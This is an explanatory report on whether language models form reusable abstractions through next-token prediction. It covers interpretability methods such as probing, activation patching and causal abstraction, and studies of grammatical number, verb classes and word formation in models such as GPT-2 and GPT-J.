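# Abstract concepts in language models and efficient learning from text

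## Next-token prediction and the two questions about abstraction

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are first trained to predict what comes next in a passage, using more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems at length, but most of the text is used in the first stage. Researchers disagree about what models learn from this prediction task. They may learn general categories and rules, such as "noun" or "capital city", that they can apply to words and situations absent from their training text. Or they may learn an enormous number of narrower patterns, which work well enough because the training text covers nearly everything.

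The disagreement matters for explaining why people can learn a language, and much else, from a small fraction of the text that these models are trained on. People constantly sort the world into general categories and reuse them, so one possible explanation is that the models need more text because they abstract too little. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### Tokens and the loss

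A model first splits text into tokens, the units it takes in and predicts. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but models differ in how they split text. One version of Llama, Meta's family of models, needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for looking inside language models. Given a string of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write a reply, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again.

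Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to the token that actually comes next. The mathematics rests on a basic rule of probability, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take as their starting point. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

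Training adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make this product as large as possible over the training text. A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to handle, so developers take the logarithm of each factor, reverse the sign and average the results. This average is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after "The Colosseum is in" a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.5, "Italy" 0.25 and "Paris" 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over all other tokens. If the next token is "Rome", the loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If it is "Italy", the loss is 2 bits, and if it is "Paris", about 4.3 bits. Training on the sentence with "Rome" adjusts the weights so that the model gives "Rome" a slightly higher probability next time. A model that gave "Rome" a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of about 0.3 bits.

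The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It has no term for truth, grammar or abstraction. In the example, "Italy" is as true a continuation as "Rome", but its loss is higher because the model gave it less probability. If training produces abstractions, it does so because they help with prediction.

There is good reason to expect some help of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, so almost every passage of any length is new. A program that counted what followed each exact string would nearly always find no earlier example. The model therefore has to treat different contexts alike in some respect, but which respect is an open question. It might group "The Colosseum is in" with sentences that share its words or, far more abstractly, with any sentence that calls for a building's location, whatever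 the building and wording. When both groupings give the same probabilities, they also give the same loss.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer design. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies GPT, Gemini and Claude as "decoder-only" transformers. Published papers document this design for the early GPT models and Gemini, and Anthropic's research publications imply it for Claude, but OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. In a decoder-only transformer, the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones.

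The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to each vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities.

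One part of each layer consists of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In simplified form, and following Ferrando and colleagues' account, a head adds this to the vector at position *i*:

output at *i* = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions *j* up to and including *i*

Here xⱼ is the vector at position *j*. The attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive, add up to one, and set how much each position contributes. The model computes them for each input by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The matrix W, which is fixed after training, determines what information the head carries over. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text in which "Aunt" appears again after an earlier mention of "Aunt Sally". One type of head matches the current "Aunt" to the earlier one and retrieves the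 word that followed it, making "Sally" a likely next token.

The other part of a layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of the block as a kind of memory, in which some of its weights detect patterns and each detector that responds adds its own stored vector to the running sum.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which hold what the model has learned, stay fixed once training ends. Here, an abstraction is an internal state that represents many different inputs as the same in some respect and guides the model's behaviour in that respect. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input, such as the current word being plural.

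People use "learning" to mean two different things. During training, text changes the model's weights. In in-context learning, a trained model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and its activations change while its weights stay fixed. A model can learn very quickly in context even if its training was extremely slow. When researchers complain about how much text models need, they usually mean the text needed for training.

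### Three tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To look for a plural feature, they would run a few thousand sentences through the model, record the activations at each noun, label the nouns singular or plural, and fit a simple formula (usually a weighted sum) that predicts the label from the activations. They would then test the formula on nouns not used in the fitting. None of this changes the model. If the formula predicts the new labels well, the information is present in the activations, but Sawant and Krejčí point out that the model may not use it.

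Causal interventions address whether a model uses an abstraction. The researcher changes activations inside a running model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The most common version is activation patching, which takes the new values from a run of the same model on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts and three runs. The first run takes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the second takes "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with the value recorded there during the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing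 that single activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the researcher tries another layer or position.

Both methods are easier to apply when the researcher already has a property in mind. The obvious alternative, recording what each unit in a model responds to, mostly fails because networks represent more features in their activations than they have units. Sawant and Krejčí call this superposition, and it can make a single unit respond to several unrelated things.

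Sparse autoencoders are a way of unpacking the mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually many more than the activation vector has entries, and it has to rebuild each activation vector x from a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the f's equal to zero

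The vector b is a constant offset. Training penalises poor reconstruction and keeps the number of active directions small, through a second penalty or a fixed limit. The word "sparse" in the name refers to this restriction. Ideally, the activation for a sentence about Michael Jordan splits into one feature for the man and another for basketball. The researcher labels each feature by looking at which texts activate it, and can test the label by turning the feature up or down in a running model.

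### Two separate questions

We can use these terms to split the puzzle into two questions. The first is whether next-token prediction produces abstractions that the model reuses. The second is whether more abstraction, or earlier abstraction, would let a model learn from less text. Answering the first does not answer the second, though people often argue as if it did.

Knowing whether a language model has abstractions does not settle how efficiently it learns or why it needs so much text. If a model sees a made-up word used once as a noun and then handles it correctly in the plural, after "the", and as the subject of a verb, it has an abstract category of nouns. But it may have needed a billion words of text to form that category, which would make it a very inefficient learner. Or the category may have formed early, with most of the text needed for facts that no category can supply, such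 as the capital of Mongolia or the plot of a particular novel. More abstraction would then save little text. A model without abstractions might also need so much text for some other reason.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, separate the two questions in the same way. They argue that modern networks combine ideas and produce novelty well enough to undercut an old argument that only systems built on explicit symbols could do so. They also grant that the models need orders of magnitude more language than people do, and they trace that need to inductive bias, meaning what a learner tends to assume beyond what its data show. In their example, two learners are given the same data, that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string, and are asked for another. One assumes that the string is about counting and answers "3,4 -> 5", while the other assumes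 that valid strings share characters with the example and answers "3,4 -> 3".

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a shortage of abstraction explains the models' appetite for text is really an argument with four premises:

1. People reach competence from far less text than language models do.
2. Abstraction is what saves people the data.
3. Next-token predictors lack abstractions, form them late, or fail to reuse them.
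4. Supplying abstraction would close much of the gap.

Hardly anyone disputes that people need less text than language models. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) puts the difference at a factor of more than 100,000. It is less clear what counts as competence. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) separates formal competence, the implicit grasp of a language's rules, from functional competence, which combines language with abilities such as causal reasoning and social understanding. The gap in how much text people and models need may well differ between the two kinds of competence.

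It is much less certain that abstraction explains why people learn so efficiently. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*. They write that people excel at finding abstract patterns and transferring them to new sequences, while many sequence-learning models cannot abstract and so use memory wastefully and transfer poorly. Tenenbaum argues that people can learn so much from so little because their brains are equipped from the start to build models of the world. If he is right, people's abstractions would owe a great deal to something that no text supplied. Korchinski and colleagues, who pursue the idea that learning works better in an abstract space, also mention the rival explanation that people learn through several senses and in contact with the things that words refer to.

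*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) raises a different difficulty for the argument. It treats vocabulary as a store of ready-made abstractions. Few people could invent number words, yet children learn them easily once the words exist. If much human abstraction comes from vocabulary, language models have access to the same source, because they train on the same words. The paper also holds that a sufficiently powerful learner, forced to predict the next word well, learns a model of the hidden structure that produced the language.

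This contradicts the claim that next-token predictors lack abstractions, but that claim is only the strongest version of premise 3. A weaker version is that abstractions form late, in which case researchers should find them in the finished model but not in copies saved early in training. Another is that models fail to reuse their abstractions, in which case the abstractions should be present but not make related things easier to learn. Patel (2026) makes a roughly similar complaint in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, arguing that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas models, even after their main training, still need many expert examples for each new skill. He doesn't attribute this to a lack of abstraction, and one can accept everything he says about data without accepting the rest of the argument.

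The last premise is the most practical, but it depends heavily on what "much" means. A method that cut the necessary text by nine tenths would be a major engineering achievement, but it would still leave a factor of 10,000 unexplained out of the original 100,000. Learning to turn concrete problems into abstract ones also takes examples, which is easy to overlook. *AbstRaL* (2025), a paper on teaching models to reason in abstract terms, works with problems such as finding one person's age from a friend's age, M, and the number of years between them, N. If the friend is younger, the answer is M + N whatever the numbers. The paper leaves open whether one can prove, under suitable definitions, that learning to get from the abstract problem to the answer takes fewer examples than learning to get there from the concrete one. Even with such a proof, a learner that starts from ordinary text would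 still need additional examples to learn to get from the concrete problem to the abstract one.

Premise 4 also doesn't depend on premise 2. Abstraction could greatly reduce the amount of text machines need even if people learn efficiently for some other reason. It would then be a useful way to train models but a poor explanation of why children need so little.

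## What an abstraction is and what would show that a model has one

Whether models lack abstractions, form them late or fail to reuse them depends on what counts as having one. In mathematical terms, an abstraction is a many-to-one map, which discards differences among its inputs. The map from English nouns to "singular" or "plural" sends "key", "farmer" and "idea" to one value and "keys", "farmers" and "ideas" to the other. Sorting nouns by whether they have an even number of letters also discards differences, but an abstraction has to keep what matters for some prediction or action. Grammatical number qualifies because writers of English need it to choose between "is" and "are", and almost nothing else about the noun matters for that choice.

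A model can have an abstraction without discarding the differences between examples. A talk abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) points out that neurons that discarded everything about individual examples could represent only one abstract variable. A language model that kept only the grammatical number of "keys" could still write "are", but it would have lost the topic of the sentence. The many-to-one map therefore runs from the activations to the value. Let h(x) be the activations that input x produces and π a function that reads a value from them. Then h("keys") and h("farmers") can differ in hundreds of entries while π(h("keys")) = π(h("farmers")) = plural. Someone can nearly always define such a π, whether or not the model uses the value, so an abstraction must also guide what the model does.

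Three other things are easy to mistake for an abstraction. A stored exemplar is a record of one case. A model that had seen "the keys are" often enough could repeat it without any general category of plurals. Some linguists think that much of human grammar also works by comparison with stored examples. A word association is a tendency for two words to occur together, such as "clerks" and "know", whatever their roles in the sentence. A probe may also pick up an encoding that the model never uses, which Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues call a spurious encoding in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). Such encodings should be common, because earlier work that they cite concluded, under a weak assumption, that a model's activations contain as much information as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore find almost anything there.

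### Four tests on grammatical number

Four tests help separate these cases. From weakest to strongest, they are invariance across instances, transfer of a probe to new conditions, causal effect under intervention, and use in a new task.

To test invariance, researchers vary the input while holding the property fixed, and check that the behaviour stays the same. For number, they usually test agreement between subject and verb. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses sentences such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. A model that only associated "clerks" with "know" would get this wrong. To pass, the model must also choose correctly in the mirror-image sentence, "The farmers near the clerk know many people". Without that requirement, a model that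 always preferred singular verbs would score 50 per cent while ignoring number. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) offers a way to measure such a bias by dividing the probability of the correct verb form by that of the incorrect one, separately for singular and plural subjects. A model with a ratio of 6 for singular subjects and 1.5 for plural ones would get both right but strongly favour the singular.

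A model can get a perfect score without having the abstraction. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would pass both farmer sentences but fail on "To the clerks, the farmer is a stranger". If the test uses common nouns, the model may just have stored the right verb forms for each one.

The transfer test examines a system's internal representations. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, applied it to recordings from monkeys' brains. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. Every 50 to 70 trials the correct responses switched without warning, and nothing on the screen showed which set of rules applied. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they had evidently inferred the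 switch. To find out how neurons represented this hidden context, the researchers trained a linear decoder (in effect, a probe) on some kinds of trial, such as rewarded ones, and tested it on others, such as unrewarded ones. They call its accuracy on the other kinds cross-condition generalisation performance. By their definition, a variable is in an abstract format if this accuracy differs significantly from what randomly placed conditions would give.

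Ordinary probing also tests on new examples, but it draws them from the same conditions as the training examples. A made-up case with three activations per word shows why the difference matters.

| Word | Parallel layout | Scattered layout |
|---|---|---|
| boy | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| boys | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| key | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| keys | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

A probe trained on all four words can decode number in both layouts. In the parallel layout it can read the second entry, and in the scattered layout it can use the formula −x + y + 2z, which gives 0 for both singular words and 1 for both plurals. A probe trained only on "boy" and "boys" learns that a 1 in the second entry means plural, because those words differ only in that entry in either layout. That rule is also right for "key" and "keys" in the parallel layout, but it gets both of them wrong in the scattered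 one. The probe would do better in some other random layouts, but on average it would do no better than chance.

Bernardi and colleagues found several variables in an abstract format in the hippocampus, in two parts of the prefrontal cortex and in simulated neural networks. The format may take time to develop. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, cells that distinguished two contexts with one set of colours tended not to do so with another set early in learning. By the end of learning, a decoder trained on one set also worked on the other.

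For grammatical number, the result depends heavily on the conditions the researcher picks. Lasri and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides rather than predicting the next token. They found that BERT used separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, even though a linear probe trained on both together recovered nearly all the information about number. The probe's success therefore did not show that BERT has a single category of number. Training a probe on nouns and testing it on verbs would have been a better check. Successful transfer can also be misleading. A probe that had learned to detect a final "s" would transfer from "boys" to "keys", fail on "children", and get verbs backwards, since "knows" is singular.

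Interventions test whether the model uses the information. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that BERT chose the correct verb form 91 per cent of the time before researchers altered its encoding of subject number, and the wrong form up to 85 per cent of the time afterwards. Lasri and colleagues erased the encoding. If r is an activation vector and θ is the direction that a linear probe uses to detect number, the new vector is

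r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

This removes only the part of r that lies along θ. The researchers then trained another probe on the new vectors, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could recover number. The results gave them strong evidence that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for agreement. They also found that this information moves from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other tokens in the sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews experiments of this type and describes them as preliminary evidence that models represent syntactic features.

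Interventions can also suggest a causal link that does not exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with normal English agreement and one additional unit, which records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so gender cannot affect the verb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gender unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that another unit, which does control the verb, is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. A researcher takes the sum of the two units as the candidate feature. The sum is −4 for "The man next to the counter" and 2 for "The woman next to the counter". Patching the second value into the first run raises the sum by 6, and because the patch moves both units equally, it adds 3 to each. The verb unit goes from −1 to 2 and the model writes "are", so the subject's gender appears to control the number of the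 verb.

In this example, running the unaltered model is enough, since it writes "is" after both sentences. Sutter and colleagues report that a standard search method also found such "parasite features" in actual models, in experiments on agreement and two-digit addition.

The strongest test is whether the model can use the property in a new task. A category that works only for verb agreement is much narrower than a concept of number. One could invent a game in which sentences with plural subjects end in "blick" and all others end in "dax", give the model a few examples with regular plurals, and then test it on "The children slept". Learning the game from very few examples would suggest that the model already had the category and was reusing it. The evidence would be weaker if the training text contained similar grammar exercises, or if some simpler cue separated the examples. Failure would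 also be hard to interpret, because a model could have the category and misunderstand the game.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

The intervention test can cover a whole algorithm as well as a single property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

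Causal abstraction is a precise account of what it would mean for a network to carry out that algorithm. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One function, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i))

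for every change i that the translation covers. In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network built by hand. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers standing for the first two objects. Both units are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Together the units correspond to the algorithm's first comparison, if we ignore which unit is positive and by how much. To test this, a researcher can run the network on an input in which the first pair matches and the second does not, so that the correct answer is "no". The researcher then overwrites the two units with their values from a run in which the first pair did not match. Two mismatched pairs show the same relation, so the algorithm's answer changes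 to "yes", and the network's answer should change too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

In networks that learn from examples, sets of units rarely match variables this neatly. Earlier work by Geiger and others found no sets of units that matched the two comparisons in a network that had learned the same task. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same vectors with different axes. In practice, the method therefore needs an alignment map, a reversible function that turns activations into a new set of variables. Researchers usually train this map to maximize interchange accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps may work, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes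 the related point that agreement under intervention does not establish where in the network each variable is.

A more serious problem arises if the map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that some activation vector in each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, the proof works because each input has its own activation vector, which identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from that vector. The map can also ensure that each swap results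 in a vector that produces the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

The experiments in the 2025 paper go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot perform the task. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested models from Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage. Linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely, although they sometimes scored higher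 than the model did.

They advise choosing the map case by case. If researchers have reason to think that the model encodes a property linearly, they should use a linear map. Otherwise, they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a strange and complicated map, since the map provides a way to control the network. But they say that not every such match explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. A child who uses the general algorithm to solve the pairs task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, so a useful map has to cover arrows as well.

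The 2025 experiments support this demand. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map had low accuracy when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore helps but is not enough, particularly since linear maps can pick up parasite features. A convincing result would also hold for words the map was not trained on, and would disappear when researchers repeated the search on an untrained copy of the model.

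### Rule-based tasks and their statistical doubles

A model might also pass a behavioural test because it has learned statistical patterns that usually accompany a rule, instead of the rule itself. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The player sees a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles, with one red tile showing, and has to uncover all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In the abstract version, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, including symmetry, a copied shape, a rectangle and a pyramid.

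For each rule, the researchers also made boards with similar statistics but no rule, which they call metamers. They trained a small neural network to predict one hidden tile from the other 48. Starting from a random board, they reset each tile in turn to red or blue according to the network's predictions, and repeated this sweep 20 times. The metamers resembled the rule-based boards in their balance of red and blue, and in how often neighbouring pairs and triples of tiles matched. Only the pyramid and symmetry boards differed significantly from their metamers on any of these measures.

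Eight hundred people each played only one type of board. They uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-based boards than on the metamers, after adjustment for board difficulty. The main artificial player, a recurrent network trained separately on each type of board, showed the opposite pattern, as did three other designs, including a transformer. People beat the recurrent network on seven of the eight rules, and it beat them on seven of the eight sets of metamers, although its overall advantage on metamers was not statistically significant. The network sometimes chose a tile that the rule guaranteed to be blue.

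The pattern had exceptions. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on their metamers, and the recurrent network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses. The comparison was also uneven, because each network had millions of practice games on its type of board, while people had no specific training but had seen shapes all their lives. A neural network also produced the metamers, so their regularities may be easy for neural networks to learn. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to play rule-based boards well without learning the rule, but it is much weaker evidence about large language models. The transformer in the study was trained only on small grids, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on large datasets might produce the missing abstractions.

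### Whether a concept needs more

Some philosophers would say that a system could pass all four tests and still lack concepts. Under the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), someone who can think that Ann is happy and that Ben is tall must also be able to think that Ann is tall and that Ben is happy. A system that could handle only the combinations it had met would not have the concept "tall". In this report, a concept is an abstraction that can apply to new cases and combine with others. This requirement is weaker than Evans's, because he wanted the combinations to be unrestricted. The difference is partly one of degree, and researchers can test how freely a system combines concepts by trying unusual combinations.

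Others require a concept to refer to something in the world. On this view, a concept is about gold only if it has some causal connection with the metal. A model trained only on text might then have no concept of gold, however well it wrote about gold, or it might have one second-hand, through the people who wrote the text. Patching activations can't show which of these is true.

Geiger and colleagues take a position closer to the four tests. Following a common line in philosophy, they hold that an internal state often gets its content from its role in the system. A state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. A suitable probe can provide evidence for the first condition and an intervention for the second, but the third is harder to establish. Suppose a model treats "news" as plural and writes "the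 news are bad". It could have the category of plural nouns and be misapplying it to "news", or it could be correctly applying a slightly different category, "plural nouns and 'news'". The second description fits the model's behaviour better, and Geiger and colleagues accept that calling the output a mistake means preferring a simpler but less accurate description. Someone who thinks that concepts need reference can answer more directly that English grammar, not the model, determines whether "news" is plural.

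## Word classes: general categories or stored examples

Speakers sort words into classes such as nouns, adjectives and verbs of motion, and they can use a new member of a class in ways they have never heard. In 1958, Jean Berko showed that children who had just heard the made-up word "wug" could supply the plural "wugs". Researchers on child language disagree about how this ability develops. Researchers can now study the question in language models by saving copies of a model throughout its training and testing each one.

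### Two accounts of how children learn

On the abstraction-first account, children connect what they hear to general categories early, and later learn how individual words are used. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) reviews the evidence for this account. Young children can work out the meaning of a sentence with an unfamiliar verb from its syntax alone. They also say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard from an adult. The child seems to have a general pattern for saying that someone causes a change in someone else, and extends it to a word that doesn't allow it.

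On the exemplar-first account, children begin by storing particular pieces of language and form categories later, through repetition and comparison. Its supporters point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence structures they have heard with it, and that they are slow to master even basic word order. In 2020, Ben Ambridge defended a radical version in which speakers never need stored abstractions. A child who wants the plural of "wug" could compare it with remembered words such as "bug" and "rug" and form the plural the same way.

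If abstraction comes first, the verbs in a class should start to behave alike before their individual differences appear. The order should be reversed if stored examples come first.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, an early transformer, using copies saved at 450 points over 400,000 training steps. They chose four classes of verb: 35 dative verbs such as "give" and "sell", 36 motion verbs such as "go" and "walk", 16 reciprocal verbs such as "speak" and "meet", and 16 verbs like "spray" and "load". They took natural sentences containing these verbs and cut each off just before the noun that follows "to the" or "with the". That noun is usually a recipient after "sell" and a place after "walk". They compared only classes that share a preposition, dative with motion verbs ("to") and reciprocal with "spray" verbs ("with"), so the preposition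 couldn't explain any difference between them.

For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all its sentences. They then measured how far apart two verbs were with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P and Q are the two verbs' probability distributions, and H(P) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of P, which measures how spread out P is. If P and Q are identical, averaging them changes nothing and D is 0. If they have no tokens in common, D is at its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms).

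Suppose, with invented numbers, that only "family" and "airport" can come next, and that the model gives "family" a probability of 0.9 after "give", 0.7 after "sell" and 0.1 after "go". The divergence is about 0.03 between the two dative verbs, "give" and "sell", compared with 0.37 between "give" and the motion verb "go", and 0.21 between "sell" and "go".

Jian and Manning measured item learning as the average divergence between verbs of the same class. For class learning, they counted the verbs that were significantly closer to their own class than to the other one. For dative and motion verbs, class distinctions appeared about 50 steps before verbs of the same class began to differ. For the other two classes, both changes began at the same time. Differences within classes kept growing until the end of training, long after the distance between classes had peaked.

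The training text might have produced this order in any learner. To check, Jian and Manning built an exemplar-first baseline that counted the words appearing near each verb. Its dative verbs at first became less similar to one another, because each had happened to occur with different words. They became more similar as the counts grew, and class distinctions became clear only then.

A second experiment covered transitive and intransitive verbs, as well as relative clauses such as "The person that they sold the land to". Class-level behaviour again appeared as soon as any item-level behaviour did. However, the model learned relative clauses at different times for different verb types, typically starting around step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs. Its early knowledge of the construction was therefore narrower than a linguist's general category.

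The study tested only one small architecture in one language, though the results held across three training runs. It measured the model's predictions but not how its internal representations changed. Still, it is evidence against the idea that abstractions form late. GPT-2 was already beginning to separate dative from motion verbs at step 300, within the first tenth of a per cent of its training steps. It may have needed far more text to do so reliably.

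### Memorisers that seem to abstract first

The 50-step lead is weaker evidence for abstraction than it looks. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, simulated learners that could only memorise. Each verb's predictions came entirely from that verb's own observations, so nothing the learner saw with "sell" could affect "give". One type of learner estimated the probability of word t after verb v as

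P(t | v) = (count of t after v + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of observations of the verb and V is the number of possible words, 1,000 in the simulations. The constant k acts like k imaginary observations of every word. A single real observation changes the estimate greatly when k is small but only slightly when k is large.

When k was 0.1 or less, item differences came first in about 98 to 99 per cent of runs. When k was 0.5, each order occurred in about 40 per cent of runs. When k was 1, class distinctions came first in 70 per cent of runs and item differences in 17 per cent. Jian and Manning used k = 0.5 in their baseline, but their vocabulary was much larger, so these percentages don't apply directly to their model. Houghton and Kapatsinski also tried a learner that moved smoothly towards the true probabilities with no random noise, and class distinctions came first in 85 per cent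 of its runs.

The reason lies in how the two onsets are defined. The class test checks whether a verb is consistently closer to its own class, however small the distances are. The item test requires the average distance within classes to exceed a fixed threshold of 0.01. In the example above, suppose a cautious memoriser has moved a fifth of the way from even odds to the final probabilities. It gives "family" a probability of 0.58 after "give", 0.54 after "sell" and 0.42 after "go". The divergence between "give" and "sell" is 0.0008, far below the threshold, while the divergence between "give" and "go" is about sixteen times as large. With enough verbs, the class test would detect that pattern well before the average distance within classes exceeded 0.01.

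Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that GPT-2 is such a memoriser, and it clearly isn't one in the strict sense. All words share its weights, so training on a sentence with "sell" can also change its predictions for "give". But the order of the two onsets cannot show that this sharing amounts to abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the two kinds of knowledge are separable in a neural network, since part of what a network learns about "give" also applies to "sell". New words and unseen constructions are a better test, because a learner that kept every word separate would have no basis for predicting them.

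### New nouns by rule or by analogy

English adjectives in -able strongly favour -ity when they become nouns ("available", "availability"), and those in -ish take -ness ("selfish", "selfishness"), but adjectives in -ive and -ous vary between the two. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used this variation to compare rules with analogy. They argue that tests of subject-verb agreement can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because both predict the same behaviour on such a regular pattern.

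They studied GPT-J, a model whose training text is public, and fitted two older models of human learning to adjectives and nouns from that text. An earlier version of the paper, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), explains how these two models work. The rule model finds what pairs of words have in common, merges these patterns into more general rules, and applies the most accurate rule that fits a new word. The exemplar model stores the words themselves. It adds up a new adjective's similarities to the stored adjectives that take -ity, does the same for -ness, and chooses the ending with the higher total. Both had one version that counted every distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence.

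The researchers then presented 50 made-up adjectives of each kind, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded which noun each system preferred. The rule and exemplar models made identical choices on -able and -ish. For the two variable classes, the table gives the percentage of choices that matched GPT-J's and the percentage that matched those of 22 native speakers.

| System | GPT-J, -ive | GPT-J, -ous | People, -ive | People, -ous |
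|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word once | 66 | 66 | 72 | 56 |
| Rules, every occurrence | 66 | 61 | 68 | 52 |
| Exemplars, each word once | 62 | 61 | 76 | 64 |
| Exemplars, every occurrence | 69 | 70 | 70 | 52 |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44 | 40 |

The systems form different nouns from the made-up adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "pepulativity", because its best rule adds -ity after "-tive". The exemplar model also predicts "pepulativity" if it counts each word once. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the exemplar model that counts every occurrence predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

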